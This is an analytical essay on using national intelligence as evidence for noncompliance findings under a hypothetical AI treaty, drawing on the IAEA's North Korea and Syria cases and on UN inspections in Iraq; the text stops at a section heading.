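# National intelligence as evidence in international findings of noncompliance with AI agreements

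## Why a finding against a state may need national intelligence

An international agreement limiting artificial intelligence (AI) would commit governments to rules about what they and their companies may build, such as a rule that nobody trains a model above a certain size without declaring it first. Some arms control treaties have a verification body to check that parties keep such promises. This is an international organisation, usually with a technical staff and a governing council of states. The council can make a finding of noncompliance, a formal decision that a party has broken the agreement. The first sign of a breach may well come from national intelligence, which covers everything a state's agencies collect, including satellite pictures, intercepted messages, informants' reports, and hacked or stolen files. No publicly known AI agreement has a body that makes such findings, so most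 of the evidence on how these bodies use intelligence comes from nuclear, chemical, biological and missile disputes, and from courts.

Suppose, though, that such an agreement exists. State A tells the verification body that its rival, State B, is training a large model at an undeclared cluster, meaning a group of AI chips large enough to fall under the agreement but never reported. State A says the cluster is at an old aluminium smelter, gives the coordinates, and adds that training began in March, but it will not say how it knows. Its source may be an engineer at the site who would go to prison if exposed, or a cable tap that State B would quickly cut if it found out. State B says the accusation is made up. The accusation may well be true, but State A also has a strong interest in slowing its rival down.

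### Who makes a finding, and out of what

Usually, one group investigates a suspected violation and another decides whether it occurred. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, the Secretariat collects evidence and reports on it, and a Board of Governors of 35 states decides whether a country is in noncompliance. The Agency's statute requires the Board to report any finding of noncompliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. The evidence therefore has to persuade both analysts who can read a satellite image and diplomats who vote on instructions from their capitals.

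A finding against State B would require several conditions to all be met. A rule must have bound State B at the time. The chips must exist, exceed the threshold and be training a model, since running a finished one might be legal. State B must have failed to declare the work, and it must be responsible for whoever runs the site. One piece of intelligence rarely establishes all of them. For example, a photograph may show a building with a lot of cooling equipment but not what the computers inside are doing.

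Another kind of finding avoids much of this difficulty. Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, the Board can find that the Agency is "not able to verify" that a state has diverted no nuclear material, which is much easier to show than diversion itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, notes that inspectors could similarly presume a violation of an AI agreement if a state refuses to cooperate, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation. If State B refuses to let inspectors into the smelter, the council may then be able to make a finding without knowing what is inside.

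A finding can rely on State A's information to different degrees. Inspectors may use the information only as a lead on where to look, not as evidence for the finding. They visit the smelter, count the chips, and report what they counted, and the council does not have to hear about the engineer. The information may instead corroborate other evidence, for example if the Secretariat has already noticed that State B's chip inventory is 12,000 short and State A's report accounts for the gap. Or it may be the main basis of the finding, because inspectors never got in or got in too late. Then the council has to decide whether it believes State A, and State B has to answer evidence that it may not be allowed to see.

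Originator control, the rule that whoever receives intelligence may not pass it on without the supplier's consent, makes the last of these roles awkward. The rule causes little difficulty when the information is a lead, since a handful of officials can act on it. When the finding depends on the information, the Secretariat may be convinced by something it cannot show to the states that vote, one of which may be the accused. The rule also weakens corroboration. Two governments may each report the smelter to the body, and both reports may come from the same engineer. Independent corroboration means support from a source that does not derive from the first one, so a body that cannot ask where a report came from cannot tell whether it has independent corroboration.

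All of this assumes a council with more than two members. In a council of two, the accused state would hold half the votes. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. A jointly governed technical secretariat would compare reports of chip use with inventories and request access when something looked wrong. The parties would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. But Daley concedes that no cryptographic protocol can decide who is trusted to judge ambiguous evidence.

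### What treaties mean by national technical means

Arms control treaties recognise one part of national intelligence, known as national technical means. These are a state's own means of remote monitoring, such as satellites and signals collection, used to check another state's compliance. The phrase entered treaty law in 1972, notably in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences until the United States withdrew in 2002. The negotiators left the phrase undefined. The treaty relied on photographic satellites, which the United States did not officially admit to having until President Carter did so in 1978.

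Under Article XII of the ABM Treaty, each party was to use its national technical means of verification, such as satellites, "in a manner consistent with generally recognized principles of international law". Each promised not to interfere with the other's means when they were used that way, which would have prohibited blinding a satellite with a laser. Each also promised not to use deliberate concealment that impeded verification. The article protected only the collection of information. If the Americans saw something suspicious, they could raise it in a joint commission, where the Soviet side could disagree.

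Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is still not in force, a state that suspects a secret test may request an on-site inspection. Article IV lets it base the request on data from the treaty's own sensor network, on "relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. The state must have obtained its information consistently with international law, and the treaty also requires respect for the sovereignty of states. The request then needs 30 votes in the 51-member Executive Council. A satellite image can therefore help to start an inspection, but the inspection still has to find evidence of a test.

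These clauses do not easily cover the engineer at the smelter. He provides testimony, which is hard to describe as technical information from remote monitoring. No government would promise not to interfere with him, since that would amount to a promise not to arrest spies. When China signed the test-ban treaty, it declared its opposition to the use of "espionage or human intelligence" to infringe its sovereignty in the name of verification.

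Hacking is the harder case. A server log is technical information on any ordinary reading, but State A got it by breaking into a computer on State B's territory, and governments disagree about whether that violates international law. The duties that go with national technical means, such as not interfering with verification, would also stop making sense. If hacking counted, State B would breach that duty whenever it patched a security hole. The SALT II treaty of 1979 is a partial precedent for restricting such protections, since it forbade each side to encrypt data from missile tests where doing so impeded verification. A similar rule for data centres would be very hard to accept, because encryption there protects ordinary customers as well as anyone violating the agreement.

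A verification body can still read an informant's report or a stolen log, but the supplier can claim no treaty protection for the source, and the accused state can attack how the material was obtained without addressing its contents. Drafters of an AI agreement have to decide whether to widen the old clauses to cover such sources or leave them unprotected.

### Why agencies and inspectors need each other

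*International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) makes the most direct case for sharing intelligence anyway. James Acton, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that intelligence agencies and verification bodies have complementary strengths. States regard the verification body as legitimate, so they let it inspect their territory, where it can check declared activities and confirm or disprove an allegation of cheating. Agencies are more flexible and better at finding preliminary evidence of a secret programme, but the verification body can act on that evidence only if the agency shares it. Acton observes that arms control agreements generally permit such sharing, and that it remains controversial but seems to have become more common, particularly in the IAEA's investigation of Iran. He considers it critical to effective verification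 despite the risks on both sides.

An agency that shares intelligence mainly risks its sources and methods, which are the people, devices and techniques it could lose if they were disclosed. An international secretariat employs nationals of many countries, and some of them may report to their own governments. Even coordinates alone could help State B find the source. If only nine people knew about the smelter, State B's security service has only nine people to question. If a tip turns out to be wrong, the agency will also have less credibility when it offers the next one.

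A verification body that uses national intelligence risks its reputation for impartiality, which Acton says is what gets it access to sites. If it acts on State A's information and finds nothing, State B will say that its rival is steering the inspectors. State A can also choose what to share, so the body may receive excellent, accurate information about A's enemies and none about its friends. A state could even forge evidence.

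State B may suspect that the accusation is a pretext for an inspection. A similar worry arose in the test ban negotiations. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, Khrushchev was offering three on-site inspections a year under a comprehensive ban, and Washington wanted seven. Inspections were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also an opportunity for espionage. Other disagreements remained, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests. Inspecting a large AI cluster raises the same difficulty, since the chips used to train a prohibited model may also be used for commercial research and military work.

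### What would give away a hidden training run

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The first is checking that declared uses of large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips used over several months, comply with the rules. The second is checking that there are no undeclared uses, which includes ruling out hidden data centres and large scattered collections of chips. Inspectors can learn a lot about declared sites, but the power meters and network taps installed there do not reveal undeclared sites.

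Several kinds of trace might reach an intelligence agency instead:

- Chip purchases. Invoices, customs records and shell companies can show that thousands of advanced chips went to a buyer with no obvious use for them. They seldom show which building the chips ended up in.
- Power and cooling. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, draws up to 700 watts, and perhaps twice that once servers, networking and cooling are included. Ten thousand of them would need about 14 megawatts, which a working smelter could easily hide. A much larger cluster would need substations and cooling plant that satellites can see.
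- Staff. Specialists change jobs, stop publishing, or move in numbers to a town with no known laboratory.
- Messages. An intercepted conversation can show that managers knew the site should have been declared. Nothing photographed from orbit can show that.
- Logs. Records of the training run come closest to direct proof of what the chips did. They are also text files, and someone who has seen real ones could fake them.

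The last item requires authentication, which means testing whether a record is what its supplier says it is. Authentication does not establish that the record's contents are true, since a genuine log may contain false entries.

Daley warns that monitoring could reveal too much about a lab, because data on power consumption, satellite imagery, hiring, publications and supply-chain movements could be combined with its compliance reports to reveal its development schedule. An analyst would combine the same data to look for a large frontier run, which Daley thinks is "a reasonably visible industrial event" that can generate evidence before the model is finished.

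The site could be outside State B. Chinese companies can rent computing power in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict their access to advanced chips there, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Daley treats a run spread over several firms or countries as a problem of accounting and attribution, separate from detecting one secret cluster. An agency might find every part of such a run and still be unable to show whose it was.

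Detection also has to be quick, because a trained model is a set of files that State B can copy elsewhere, leaving the smelter full of idle chips. In Daley's words, a regime that detects the training run only after that "provides information, not a warning". The need for speed favours a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a site that another party suspects, and therefore favours using intelligence early, as a lead, before anyone has had much chance to test it.

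Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, including national intelligence, and think that any single layer, fully built, could verify compliance on its own. Better technology could therefore eventually make intelligence unnecessary, but they expect the layers that rely on features inside chips or devices attached to them to remain open to circumvention until research has advanced a good deal. The layers that rely on people (whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence) could be ready much sooner. Intelligence has precedents, and a state may be able to gather it without anyone's cooperation. Its drawbacks, in their assessment, are that it is more adversarial, that its effectiveness is unclear, and that third parties find it harder to verify. An agreement signed in the next few years would probably rely heavily on intelligence, and the council would consist largely of such third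 parties.

### Where talks between the United States and China stand

The United States and China, the two governments most likely to be State A and State B, have started talking about AI, but the public record doesn't show them discussing verification. They had just held their first AI dialogue when Roytburg (2026) wrote *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* in late September. At the Washington summit that week, they agreed to meet again and to set up a channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which differ mainly in vocabulary and slightly in timing. The White House uses President Trump's term "super intelligence", and its text schedules the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text schedules it "in November 2026". Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super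 intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would qualify.

An incident channel is more limited than a verification body. A government would naturally use it to warn the other about an accident, often its own. State A's letter about the smelter is an accusation, and nothing announced in September designates anyone to receive it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda on 10 November as exchanging practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

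Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military understanding appeared in no written statement after the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump also announced "joint guardrails" but gave no details of their content or timing.

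It is unconfirmed whether the separate dialogue session took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, gave the 27th as the agreed date. A caption accompanying Caixin's commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, published on 24 November 2026, still described the session as due that month. The Reuters, NPR and VOA reports on Shenzhen do not mention verification of AI limits, though officials may have raised it in private.

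Scholars have gone further than the officials. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by a group that included Chinese and American academics, examines how to turn governance goals into claims that each side can check. It finds that workable arrangements still need research and testing. Expectations of the official track are lower. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official whom VOA cited before the November meeting, thought the September results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. In the same report, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that even the incident channel would last only if the two sides could protect the sensitive information that passed through it.

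## Satellite images before the IAEA Board: North Korea in 1993 and Syria in 2011

The IAEA's Board found North Korea in noncompliance in 1993 and Syria in 2011. In both cases, other governments gave the Agency satellite images, which inspectors could compare with their own measurements. Both disputes were about plutonium, which states can use to make nuclear weapons. A reactor produces plutonium inside uranium fuel. A reprocessing plant then dissolves the used fuel and separates the plutonium, leaving radioactive waste.

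### How the samples contradicted North Korea's account

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force in April 1992. In May it gave the IAEA an initial report listing its nuclear material and facilities, the most important of which were a small reactor and a reprocessing plant at Yongbyon. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, when operators processed some damaged fuel rods and obtained about 90 grams, far less than the several kilograms needed for a bomb.

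Inspectors tested this history by sampling the plutonium and the waste, and by wiping surfaces inside the plant to pick up dust. American laboratories reportedly did some of the more delicate analysis, so the results were a little less independent of Washington than they might look.

One check was the age of the plutonium. Reactor plutonium includes some plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. A sample measured in 1992 would contain roughly 5 atoms of americium for every 100 remaining atoms of plutonium-241 if it had been separated in 1991, 10 if in 1990, and 16 if in 1989. If North Korea had reprocessed only once, every sample should have given the same date. The results instead pointed to separation in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

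Inspectors also compared the plutonium with the waste. The share of plutonium-240 in fuel's plutonium rises the longer the fuel stays in a reactor, so traces left in the waste should have the same composition as the plutonium separated from the same fuel. At Yongbyon they did not match, so there was waste, plutonium or both that the inspectors had not seen. The Agency concluded that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, but it could not tell whether the amount was grams or kilograms.

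### What the American images added

The inspectors needed to sample the missing waste to work out how much plutonium North Korea had separated. American satellites had photographed two places near the plant where it might be. One was an old outdoor waste store that the North Koreans had covered with soil and planted over. The other was a building whose lower floor, visible during construction, looked suitable for tanks of liquid waste. Later images showed earth heaped around that floor, making the building look single-storey. When inspectors visited it in 1992, they saw only the upper floor, which their hosts described as a military workshop.

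The images showed what had been at both places before the inspectors first arrived, and that somebody had since disguised it. The inspectors had no other way to see this. The images could not show whether either place contained waste.

On 9 February 1993 Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, requested a special inspection of both sites. The standard safeguards agreement allows such an inspection, in addition to routine ones, when the information a state provides is not enough for the Agency to do its job. On 22 February the Board's governors met in closed session and viewed the American images alongside the sampling results. Washington took a risk by allowing the images to be shown, since China, Libya and Syria all had seats on the Board.

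North Korea replied that the sites were military and unrelated to its nuclear programme. It also objected that the Agency had no right to act on intelligence from another state, least of all the United States, with which it had only an armistice. It argued that letting inspectors visit sites chosen from American satellite images would expose its defences to an enemy. This was a serious objection, because a country in North Korea's position would have had some reason to refuse inspection even if it was hiding nothing.

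Blix answered that the discrepancies came from the Agency's own inspections, and that the Agency could consider what member states gave it as long as it made its own assessment. After inspectors discovered how much Iraq had hidden, the Board had already affirmed in February 1992 that the Agency was entitled to additional information and access to additional locations. On 25 February 1993 the Board called on North Korea to admit the inspectors to both sites and asked Blix to report back within a month. The Board upheld a request that drew on American intelligence, but it did not settle how much weight such intelligence should carry in a finding.

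North Korea announced on 12 March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. On 1 April the Board voted 28 to 2 to find it in noncompliance and refer the case to the Security Council. China and Libya voted against, and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstained. The Board also found that the Agency could not verify that North Korea had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. A governor who distrusted the American images could still vote for the resolution, because the samples contradicted North Korea's declaration and North Korea had openly refused access to the sites.

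North Korea suspended its withdrawal that June, but it never let inspectors examine the two sites. Nobody outside the country has been able to confirm that the sites held the missing waste.

### How the Syrian intelligence reached the Agency

In the Syrian case, the Agency received the images only after the building was gone. The building stood near the Euphrates at a place the IAEA calls Dair Alzour. American intelligence officials later said they had obtained information in the spring of 2007 showing that it was a reactor, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Shares Information on NK-Syrian Nuclear Ties*. The United States did not tell the Agency. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007, and by the end of October large-scale clearing and levelling had taken place at the site, as the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010)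 records.

Washington kept its intelligence secret for seven months after the raid because, officials told The Washington Times (2008), they wanted to avoid provoking Syria into military retaliation. On 24 April 2008 the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) accused Syria of having built a covert reactor capable of producing plutonium, with North Korean help. The IAEA's 2010 report gives April 2008 as the date the agency received the information, but its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2009) gives May.

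The allegations were detailed enough to test. They described a gas-cooled reactor that used graphite to slow the neutrons and had no equipment for generating electricity. It was not yet operating and contained no nuclear material. Three other places in Syria were allegedly connected with it. Inspectors visited Dair Alzour in June 2008, nine months after the bombing, and found particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria then stopped cooperating on the substance of the matter.

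### What the Agency made of the evidence

The Director General gave his main assessment three years later in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011), dated 24 May. Analysts measured the outside of the building from commercial satellite images taken between 2001 and 2007. After allowing for the part below ground, they found its dimensions comparable with those of the Yongbyon reactor.

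The evidence about the building's interior came mostly from governments. Two member states supplied images taken shortly after the raid, when the bombs had exposed it. The Agency identified a large central hall, a cylindrical radiation shield, a containment structure, shielding for heat exchangers and a pond for used fuel. It also bought a radar image of the ruin and found it consistent with the supplied images "within the limits of the resolution". One government had also published photographs of a reactor vessel, supposedly taken at the site. The Agency called them only "not inconsistent" with its own estimate of the containment's size, but used them to calculate that the core had 843 fuel channels.

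The evidence about cooling depended much less on trusting another government, because inspectors had seen the pumping station themselves. They judged that it could cool a reactor with a thermal power of 25 megawatts, far more cooling than a missile building would need. Satellite images showed how the pipes had run before the raid.

Syria offered an innocent explanation for nearly every piece of evidence, and the Agency answered each one:

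| Syria's explanation | The Agency's reply |
|---|---|
| The building had a missile-related purpose. | Its layout, openings and water supply made missile assembly, storage or launching unlikely. |
| The area lacked enough reliable electricity for a nuclear facility. | The site had buried high-voltage equipment, and inspectors saw all the river pumps running. The supply was possibly sufficient. |
| The pumps served a civilian water treatment plant about 5 km away. | Before the raid the pumps had no connection to that plant. Syria installed one afterwards. |
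| The uranium particles came from the missiles that destroyed the building. | The shape and distribution of the particles made this improbable. |
| Syria bought barite, a mineral that can improve radiation shielding in concrete, for hospital treatment rooms. | The shipping documents gave its use as acid filtration, and the buyer stopped the deliveries after the raid. |
| The sites were military, so Syria owed the Agency no further information. | The safeguards agreement has no military exemption, and the Agency had offered ways to protect secrets. |

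These replies vary in strength. The water pipes damage Syria's case, because Syria altered them after the raid in a way that made its story look better. The barite proves rather little, since the Agency said only that it could not exclude a nuclear use.

The uranium particles were the most important physical evidence, but the Agency never established where they came from. Israel could have helped to rule out Syria's explanation by disclosing what its munitions were made of, but the Agency noted that it had received no additional information from Israel. A government that supplies intelligence, or acts on it, may withhold a detail that would make the evidence more convincing.

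The Agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. It added in a note that absolute proof of compliance or noncompliance is impossible, and that it must draw reasonable inferences from everything available. It declined to assess the three other locations. Yukiya Amano, by then Director General, defended reaching a conclusion without Syria's help. Nuclear Engineering International quotes him as saying that Syria had been given ample time to cooperate and that the Agency had enough information.

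### The divided vote

On 9 June 2011 the Board adopted a resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). Its preamble repeats the words "very likely", but the finding itself treats Syria's construction of an undeclared reactor, and its failure to provide the design information, as an established breach. A council probably has to turn a probability into a formal finding at some point, since a state is either in noncompliance or it is not. However, neither document explains how likely a breach must be before the Board may find one.

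The IAEA did not publish the vote, but diplomats told the news agency AFP that 17 states voted in favour and 6 against, with 11 abstaining and one absent (Seed Daily, *IAEA reports Syria to UN over nuke allegations*). Azerbaijan, China, Ecuador, Pakistan, Russia and Venezuela voted no. The specialist blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) pointed out that fewer than half of the Board's 35 members had supported the resolution, and that they had done so without a firm judgment from the Agency that the building was a reactor.

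The quality of the evidence only partly explains the division. The same blog post connected Russian and Chinese opposition with NATO's intervention in Libya that spring, and the American resolution came while the Syrian government was killing protesters. Even so, the Carnegie Endowment (2011) thought the method might not gain acceptance. The Board had made its finding although inspectors had been unable to check anything at the site since June 2008, and many non-aligned states no longer trusted the Secretariat on verification. Carnegie expected the Russian and Chinese votes to prevent any Security Council action.

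### What the Agency lost by hearing late

If the United States had told the IAEA about the building in the spring of 2007, inspectors could have asked to see it while it was still standing. An hour inside would probably have settled whether it was a reactor, since shielding, fuel channels and heat exchangers are hard to explain as parts of a missile workshop. The Board could then have relied on what inspectors saw and treated the American images as a lead.

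By June 2008 the Syrians had removed much of the equipment, then demolished the rest of the building and buried it, so the inspectors found only microscopic traces. The graphite particles were too small to test whether the graphite was pure enough for a reactor. The types of stainless steel were compatible with nuclear use, but other industries use them too. Syria could also say that the uranium came from the munitions used to bomb the building. The satellite images, which could have guided an inspection of the intact site, were now needed as part of the evidence of what had been there.

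Sharing the intelligence earlier would also have carried risks. Syria might have refused access, and a request naming the building would have warned it that someone was watching. Israel might have bombed the site anyway. American officials' fear of a wider war was reasonable, though it explains their silence after the raid better than their silence in the months before. But even a refusal would have been useful to the Board in 2007, because Syria would have been turning inspectors away from an intact building, as North Korea had done in 1993, and satellites could have recorded any attempt to empty it.

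The Agency complained in its 2011 report that it had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before inspectors could establish the facts. The Board noted the Agency's regret in its resolution but did not require member states to share intelligence sooner.

### What inspectors have found since 2024

The Syrian government allowed new sampling in 2024, while Bashar al-Assad was still in power, according to an AFP report carried by SpaceWar. Inspectors sampled the three locations that the original intelligence had linked to the reactor and found many particles of processed natural uranium at one of them. In a statement to the Board quoted by the Arms Control Association (2025), Rafael Grossi, the current Director General, said that some of the particles were consistent with converting uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide.

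Rebels overthrew Assad that December, and the new government gave the Agency much wider access. On 17 July 2026 the government wrote to the IAEA about another undeclared site. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026), citing the Agency's confidential report, says inspectors verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal there in August. Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered cooling infrastructure that the Agency found consistent with a reactor. Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Grossi's team also saw a store containing large quantities of graphite.

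About 55 tonnes of the uranium was in 8,808 fuel rods, according to the Turkish newspaper Dünya's *UAEA, Suriye'nin nükleer dosyasını kapattı*. This number allows a rough check on the 2011 assessment. At ten rods per fuel channel, as in the Yongbyon reactor, the 843 channels that the Agency estimated, partly from supplied photographs, would need 8,430 rods. The Syrian design may have differed, but 8,808 rods is roughly one full load for the reactor the Agency had described.

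According to *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran* (Murphy, 2026), the Agency has dropped its earlier "very likely" and now states that Syria was building a reactor and failed to declare it, along with a plant that made the fuel and the place where the fuel was stored. The new government has a motive to expose its predecessor and get the case closed, so its account deserves some caution. But tens of tonnes of reactor fuel are hard to fake, and inspectors verified the material themselves. The 2011 finding was right about the reactor. The supplied intelligence was also right that the three other locations were connected to it, which the Agency had offered no opinion on in 2011.

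Some questions remain. Inspectors found no nuclear material or equipment at two places they visited on 19 August and were still waiting for sample results (Hindustan Times, *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'*). The British representative asked for more information on where the uranium came from (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*). The design resembles Yongbyon's, as the EU (2026) told the Board, but that does not prove who helped to build the reactor. Grossi called the reactor "almost completed" and well suited to producing material for weapons, but said the former government's intentions "cannot be judged" (Murphy, 2026, *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*). The White House had said in 2008 that it had good reason to believe the reactor's purpose was not peaceful.

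On 9 September 2026 the Board unanimously ended the finding against Syria, on a proposal from Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past secret nuclear* (2026). Jordan had abstained in 2011. Because the 2026 vote was in Syria's favour, its unanimity does not mean that the states which voted no in 2011 now accept how the Board reached its 2011 decision.

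### What each Board could check for itself

In 1993 the Board had samples that the Agency's own inspectors had taken inside a declared plant. If someone had proved the American images false, the Agency would have lost its reason for asking to see those two sites, but the americium dates and the mismatch with the waste would still have contradicted North Korea's declaration.

Without the supplied images, the case against Syria would have been much weaker. The Board would still have had commercial pictures of a building the right size for a reactor, evidence of pumps that could have cooled one but had no connection to the water treatment plant they supposedly served, unexplained uranium particles and years of evasive answers. That seems enough to find that the Agency could not verify Syria's account, but probably not to call the building a reactor. The features that distinguished a reactor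 from any other large building were inside it, and the detailed evidence for them came from governments. The radar image was a useful check because the Agency had bought it independently, but it was less detailed. The Agency's report did not name the two member states whose intelligence agreed, and their agreement would not be independent corroboration if they had shared that intelligence with each other.

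The Board might have avoided some of this difficulty by following the course it took with North Korea. The Agency never formally requested a special inspection in Syria. If it had, and Syria had refused, the governors could have based a finding on the refusal, which they could establish themselves. Instead they had to decide what had stood at Dair Alzour before Syria cleared away the remains, and only 17 governors were prepared to say it was a reactor.

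## Intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq, 1991–2003

Inspectors got very little access in Syria after June 2008, but in Iraq they could usually inspect sites themselves. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to declare and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. The IAEA checked the nuclear part, and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, checked the rest. Both could inspect any site, ask to interview anyone, question Iraq's foreign suppliers and accept intelligence from governments. Iraq submitted to this after a military defeat and under an oil embargo. A great power signing an AI agreement would be unlikely to grant inspectors similar powers.

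### The programmes that intelligence helped to expose

Iraq at first denied having a nuclear weapons programme, and it declared no biological one. Shortly before the Gulf War, American agencies had expected no Iraqi bomb until the late 1990s, according to *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in a presidential commission's 2005 report on American intelligence. Defectors and other sources later revealed a nuclear programme much larger than any agency had suspected.

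In June 1991, American satellite images helped direct IAEA inspectors to a military site near Falluja. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the inspectors photographed trucks driving away with equipment for enriching uranium. In September, inspectors followed another tip to a building in Baghdad that held records of work on bomb design. In both cases the intelligence was only a lead, because the inspectors saw the equipment and read the records themselves.

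The biological programme took longer to uncover. In early 1995, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with evidence that it had imported far more bacterial growth medium in 1988 than its civilian laboratories could use. Israeli intelligence reportedly supplied the first information about these purchases. Iraq admitted that summer that it had produced biological agents, and it admitted more after Hussein Kamil, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan in August. Iraq had made about 30,000 litres of agent and filled 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads.

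Some tips were worthless. In 1994, acting on Israeli information about mobile weapons factories, inspectors stopped trucks in Baghdad marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" and found ice cream inside, according to the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*. More importantly, no agency established that Iraq had secretly destroyed most of its remaining weapons in 1991. Inspectors were comparing what Iraq had produced with what it had used or destroyed under supervision, so the secret destruction left gaps that looked like hidden stockpiles and were still unresolved in 2003.

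### How the United States used UNSCOM to eavesdrop

UNSCOM borrowed many of its specialists from governments. Some worked for intelligence services and reported to both those services and UNSCOM. Inspection teams often assembled at an American base in Bahrain, where they were briefed on the way into Iraq and debriefed on the way out. The US government could therefore learn what the inspectors had seen even when nobody broke a rule.

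UNSCOM's leaders also agreed to some eavesdropping on the Iraqi security units that moved weapons documents and equipment out of the inspectors' way. Time reported that Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained radio scanners from Israel and that inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's chairman, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, and his colleagues thought this was becoming too dangerous.

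Ritter told the Boston Globe that the United States took over the listening system in 1998 and had not briefed UNSCOM on the results by the time he resigned that August. Butler denied handing over control. According to the Arms Control Association, American officials said they had given Butler and his American deputy, Charles Duelfer, the material relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. Neither Ritter's account nor the officials' is disinterested, since he had resigned in protest at American policy and they had an operation to defend.

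A second operation was harder to defend. Gellman (1999) reported it in The Washington Post that March, citing documents and unnamed US government employees. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and for three years inspectors had to drive out to collect the tapes. In March 1996 UNSCOM began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio, through a chain of relay stations. The American technicians who built the relays were intelligence operatives, and they hid antennas inside that picked up Iraqi army communications. The intercepts helped American military planners but had little to do with prohibited weapons. The Americans told Duelfer about the interception, but not Butler or his Swedish predecessor, Rolf Ekeus.

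Ekeus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians regularly took the relays apart and should have noticed extra antennas. His objection is reasonable, but American spokesmen did not deny the story to Gellman. Two months earlier they had flatly denied planting agents in UNSCOM, and they declined to repeat that denial to him. Butler reportedly told an associate that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

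Iraq had said for years that the inspectors were spies, and the accusation the US government had dismissed as propaganda turned out to be partly true. The operation had used the system meant to monitor Iraq for years to come, so the Security Council would be harder to persuade to accept any replacement. The spying was only one reason UNSCOM collapsed. Iraq had already shut out the inspectors after American and British air strikes in December 1998, but the disclosures made it much harder for UNSCOM to return. No UN weapons inspectors worked in Iraq under a Council mandate for almost four years, and the intelligence agencies had to estimate what Iraq was doing without anyone on the ground who could check.

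### Why intelligence flowed only one way under UNMOVIC

In 1999 a UN panel recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, rather than experts on loan, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), whose staff would hold UN contracts. Its chairman, Hans Blix, had led the IAEA during the dispute with North Korea. He moved the transit base from Bahrain to Cyprus. He also bought commercial satellite images, which UNSCOM did not have access to in the early 1990s, so UNMOVIC depended less on governments for images.

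Blix also decided that UNMOVIC would accept information from intelligence agencies, and he wanted them to name sites, but it would not collect information for them in return. Mohamed ElBaradei, his successor at the IAEA, followed the same rule. Agencies could read the inspectors' reports to the Security Council, as could any government with access to them, but could not use an inspection to get a private look at an Iraqi air defence site.

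The rule has drawbacks for the agencies. If inspectors find nothing, the agency needs to know whether its source was wrong or the inspectors searched the wrong building, and it may not be able to tell from a short statement to the Council. The agency also gets nothing in return for putting its source at risk, so it has less reason to offer its best material. A contract also can't guarantee that an inspector won't talk to his own government. The rule mainly made it clear that anyone who did so was violating his obligations to UNMOVIC, which had been far from clear under UNSCOM.

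### How the IAEA recognised the Niger letters as forgeries

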